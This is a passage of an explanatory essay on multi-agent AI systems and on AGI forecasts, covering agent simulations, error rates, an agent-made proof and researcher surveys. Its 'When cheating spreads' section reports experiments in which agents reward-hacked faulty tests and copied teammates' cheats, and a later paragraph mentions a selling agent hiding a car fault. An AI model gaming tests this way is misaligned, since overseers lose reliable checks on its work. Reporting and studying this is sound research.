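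A more abstract experiment suggests that the best mix of specialists and generalists depends on the task. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of two to 16 agents on 30 mathematical tasks. The agents were simple search programs, not language models. A specialist could interpret the actions of only a few other members, while a generalist could interpret many. Generalists did better at tasks that involved finding new solutions, choosing among options or coordinating decisions. When a task had conflicting objectives, groups of specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better.

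Which group did better also depended on how widely each agent could search. When agents could try very different solutions at every step, groups of pure specialists scored 0.956 and groups of pure generalists 0.896. When agents could make only tiny changes, the specialists scored 0.628 and the generalists 0.674. An agent that takes small steps benefits from knowing what its neighbours are doing because it can judge more accurately which changes lead to improvement. For an agent that searches widely, each neighbour it understands adds more to consider, which can make good solutions harder to find.

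A "specialist" in this simulation has a narrow understanding of its colleagues, but not necessarily a narrow skill, so the results apply only loosely to a network of song generators and earnings forecasters. Still, the results suggest that no single rule for building networks will suit every job.

### Chains and crowds

Errors accumulate along a chain of agents as they do over the steps of a project. If ten agents each get their step right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. This rises to about 90% if checks catch and repair four errors in five.

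That calculation assumes a good checker. If the checker is a copy of the agent that did the work, it may misread the same sentence in the same way. Suppose that, as a result, it repairs only two errors in five. Each step then fails 3% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 74% of the time. Checkers from different developers might therefore be worth using even if they are slightly less capable.

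In practice, agents' errors often come from how they work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found that six popular systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of the tasks they received. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 recorded runs and sorts the failures into 14 types, in three groups:

- Poor design, such as unclear instructions about what each agent should do.
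- Misunderstandings between agents. For example, one agent may know that a website wants a phone number as the username and never tell the agent that has to log in.
- Inadequate checking of the result.

Adding a check to ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, raised its success rate by 15.6 percentage points. The systems in the study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now very old. The study also didn't compare groups of agents with single agents, so a failure rate of 86.7% may partly reflect hard tasks and weak models.

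Kim and colleagues did compare groups of agents with single agents. They report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator. These figures, estimated from the text the agents produced, measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent groups failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (63% compared with about 53%).

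Checking each agent separately may not be enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. For example, a good song and a good film make an unusable advertisement if their lengths don't match.

Errors matter much less when the agents are searching for a solution and only one has to find it. If 10,000 agents each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. This is useful only if there is a way to recognise the correct solution among thousands of failures. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so large groups of agents are particularly well suited to mathematics.

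### Ten thousand agents and one model

The most impressive success by a group of agents so far was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved that a solution to these equations can break down in finite time, at a point called a singularity. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

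Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that these agents all ran on one advanced, unreleased model and were directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI said the model was still being trained and was much better than earlier ones on many benchmarks, which fits a general-purpose model rather than a narrow specialist built for fluid equations. The company also tried it on all the other open Millennium Prize problems. GPT-6 Astra, another general-purpose model, then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

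The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Each agent sent an average of 270 messages, or about three an hour, and wrote some 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, for every message it sent. The agents evidently spent most of their effort on their own work and only occasionally told others about it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At Astra's public prices, which Willison used for a similar estimate, 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

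At the same pace, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to do the work that 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. In practice, the group could do something no single agent could, but this is a difference in speed and doesn't require the agents to have different skills.

Identical agents can still divide work usefully. Each can follow a different idea and build up its own notes, much as two people with the same degree can become experts on different things. Tomašev and colleagues even see an advantage in agents being copies of one model, because they are less likely to work at cross purposes. The proof therefore supports the idea that groups of agents can achieve much more than a single agent, but it gives almost no support to the idea that narrow programs can add up to general intelligence, because every member was already general. *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, similarly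 treats large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, so the members are already generally intelligent when the group forms.

### When cheating spreads

Agents that learn from each other can also learn bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code would fail that test, and code written specially to pass it would break the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

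When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in a team with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of the other agents were cheating. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

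The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. In most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to agents in general.

Still, the experiments expose a weakness in treating each agent's check as independent. Ten agents that can see each other's work tend to share mistakes. If one finds a shortcut that passes the test, the others may adopt it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Engineers can't simply isolate the agents, because good methods spread through the same record as cheats. In the experiments, the cheats that agents saw in their teammates' work were also the only kind of code that passed.

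### Who understands the job?

The most serious objection to a patchwork of narrow programs, which also applies to Kilov's archipelago, is that the generality may lie in whatever connects the skills. In a network, that would be the orchestrator, and the narrow programs would just be its tools.

One reply is that a market could replace the orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think agents could buy skills from each other without central direction, much as a city gets its bread without anyone planning it. But bakers and shopkeepers are people, who can understand an unusual order and recognise a bad loaf. A program that only forecasts earnings can't work out that it needs a translator or judge the translation.

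Markets also introduce problems that a team with one owner doesn't have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of these failures have no counterpart in Cemri's list. An agent selling a used car may serve its owner well by not mentioning a faulty gearbox, but this is a failure for the buyer.

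A better reply is that an orchestrator doesn't have to be able to do everything itself, just as a hospital's director doesn't have to be able to remove an appendix. An orchestrator that interpreted requests and judged results well could direct a network much more capable than itself. This seems right, and it defends a modest form of the patchwork hypothesis, in which a general-purpose model directs specialists, but not the idea that narrow programs would be enough by themselves.

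Another objection is that some jobs contain a part no member can do. Tomašev and colleagues reply that the network could break such a part into smaller ones or approach it differently. For instance, if no member can estimate the demand for a new product, one might survey customers while another looks up the sales of similar products. But this works only if the members can do all the smaller parts. If they can't, as with a new disease, the network must learn how or build a new member that can.

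People could fill the gaps, as Waymo's remote staff do when a car meets a situation it can't handle. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this can make the idea trivial, since a network that may ask people for anything can do whatever people can. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. The Navier–Stokes effort would not qualify, because people at OpenAI chose the problems and directed the agents.

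Their own picture of a mature economy of agents may not qualify either, because the main role it leaves to people is "orchestration and verification", the part of the work that most needs general ability.

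## What forecasters infer from narrow successes

When an AI system writes a popular song or proves a famous theorem, people often take it as a sign that general AI is close. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led three surveys in which AI researchers estimated when machines will be able to do single tasks and when they will be able to do everything.

### One question, two answers

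*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, including composing a song good enough for the American Top 40. Most respondents also estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

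Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the people the team contacted. The table shows the years by which respondents, taken together, gave each outcome a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
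| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in 2023 is large and in the wrong direction. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "every task". Some may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, despite instructions not to.

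Another change of wording halved the estimated time until machines can do every task. The estimate was 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The published dates also depend on statistical choices, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to decide how to fit a curve to them and how to combine the curves.

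The dates are therefore weak evidence of when general AI will arrive. Changes between surveys with the same wording are better evidence of how researchers' opinions changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

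An earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), describes a 2019 survey that included some of the people Grace's team had questioned in 2016. Researchers now expected AI to do several near-term tasks sooner, but the repeat respondents' date for general AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, and the shift to 2076 could easily be chance. Still, researchers don't seem to predict when general AI will arrive by adding up narrow successes.

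### Which milestones came early

| Task | Survey | 50% chance by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Researchers still put it in the future in late 2023 |
| Write a school essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | Early 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2016 | Late 2027 | "Rubberz", whose origin is disputed, reached number 58 |
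| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | Late 2059 | AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | The same proof |

The mathematics forecasts were decades too late. A strict judge might not count the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents and the 2023 question required AI to work without further human input. But few people would now expect a system that meets that condition to take until 2050.

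The laundry forecast was too early. In 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry almost 38 years before it could do research-level mathematics. If they were right in 2023 that AI could not yet fold laundry, then laundry came at most three years before mathematics, and may have come after it. One reason is probably that computers can check proofs, which lets a model practise on millions of problems, whereas a robot has to handle real clothes.

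The date in the song forecast has not arrived yet, but the forecast looks about right. It is hard to grade because the question was whether AI could compose a song good enough for the Top 40, and a song's chart position depends on much besides its quality.

Forecasts over one or two years have missed in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

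The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their group had predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. A larger group surveyed in 2025 did better. Its combined forecast was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

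### A newer panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted when AGI would arrive. Its definition of AGI was easier to meet than Grace's because it left out physical work. A commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

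The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is around 2057. That is later than the 2047 date that Grace's respondents gave in 2023 for a harder standard. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, which may explain some of the difference.

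The wording of questions may also affect forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in an earlier round, the average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer, among other feats. The later answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The abilities aren't identical, but it is hard to see why AGI should be so much further away. A reader argued that *Introducing LEAP* had misreported the earlier answers.

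The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and before the best Remote Labor Index score rose to 41.3%. Its members might give earlier dates now, but how much earlier depends on what they had expected.

### How far one success should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, or odds of 1 to 3. When new evidence appears, she should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if AGI will arrive within ten years divided by its probability if AGI won't.

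Now suppose an AI song reaches the Top 40. If AGI were near, she would have given this a 90% chance. But song generators were already good, so she would have given it a 75% chance even if AGI were distant. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. Her odds that AGI is near rise from 1:3 to 1.2:3, which is a probability of about 29%.

| What happens | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is distant | Ratio | Her 25% becomes |
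|---|---|---|---|---|
| The song reaches the Top 40 | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 29% |
| No AI song reaches the Top 40 | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 12% |
| AI does something much likelier if AGI is near | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |

Even if the hit song is impressive, it hardly changes her forecast, because people on both sides expected it. Her forecast would change more if no such song appeared. A forecaster who treats every success as strong evidence commits the first-step fallacy.

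Ten successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together raise the probability that AGI is near from 25% to 67%, but only if each were independent evidence. If faster chips made all ten possible, the later ones would add little. One model achieving all ten without being rebuilt for each would be stronger evidence, since that is much more surprising if AGI is distant.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared results with expectations using the length of software tasks, in human working time, that models could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it doubled about every 135 days. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting even faster progress, perhaps to eight-hour tasks by August. That didn't happen, which counts against the fastest forecasts even though progress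 beat the historical trend.

### Forecasting from the automation of AI research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

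These dates are far from those in the older surveys. In 2016, researchers expected it to take between 80 and 124 years to automate their own job, depending on where they had studied.

Earlier versions of the forecast relied more on a narrow skill, programming. But in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew how long a programming task an AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's software engineers. They therefore began using estimates of how much AI speeds up those engineers' work.

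The main new evidence in November came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The reasoning from METR's findings to the 2027 forecast has three main steps:

1. An index of Anthropic's test results had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast.
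2. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had been.
3. Lifland's team extended the recent trends forward. Most of their methods gave dates in 2027, though one gave mid-2028.

This evidence is more relevant to general AI than another hit song would be, because AI that speeds up AI research would bring general AI closer, while a song can only indicate that it is closer. The evidence was also a surprise, since even the group's most aggressive forecast in August was a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

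METR's surprising figure of 1.9 may also be wrong, however. With different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI would account for a speed-up of only 8%. METR called the 80% share a guess, and it removed important evidence about other causes from the public version of its report. The index consists mostly of tests with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress in research as a whole.

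The mid-2028 forecast relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated the benefit.

Other forecasters reacted to the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow development, which could prevent a superhuman researcher from arriving in 2027 even if the forecast was sound.

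### What tests with clear answers leave out

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones, where a computer can't easily check, for example, whether a research question was worth asking.

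Kapoor and colleagues' evidence is a test in which leading AI agents carried out research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected it to take 19 years for AI to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, so this is one milestone that agents had not reached early. The test measures research ability more directly than METR's index, but it shows only what the agents could do at the time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. If reviewers began to accept such papers in 2027, the case for the AI Futures Project's forecast would be much stronger.

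Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The argument about the pace of change is based on how institutions work rather than on any test of AI, so an AI that outperformed human researchers in 2027 wouldn't refute it. Such a system might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and hospitals found a faster way to run them.
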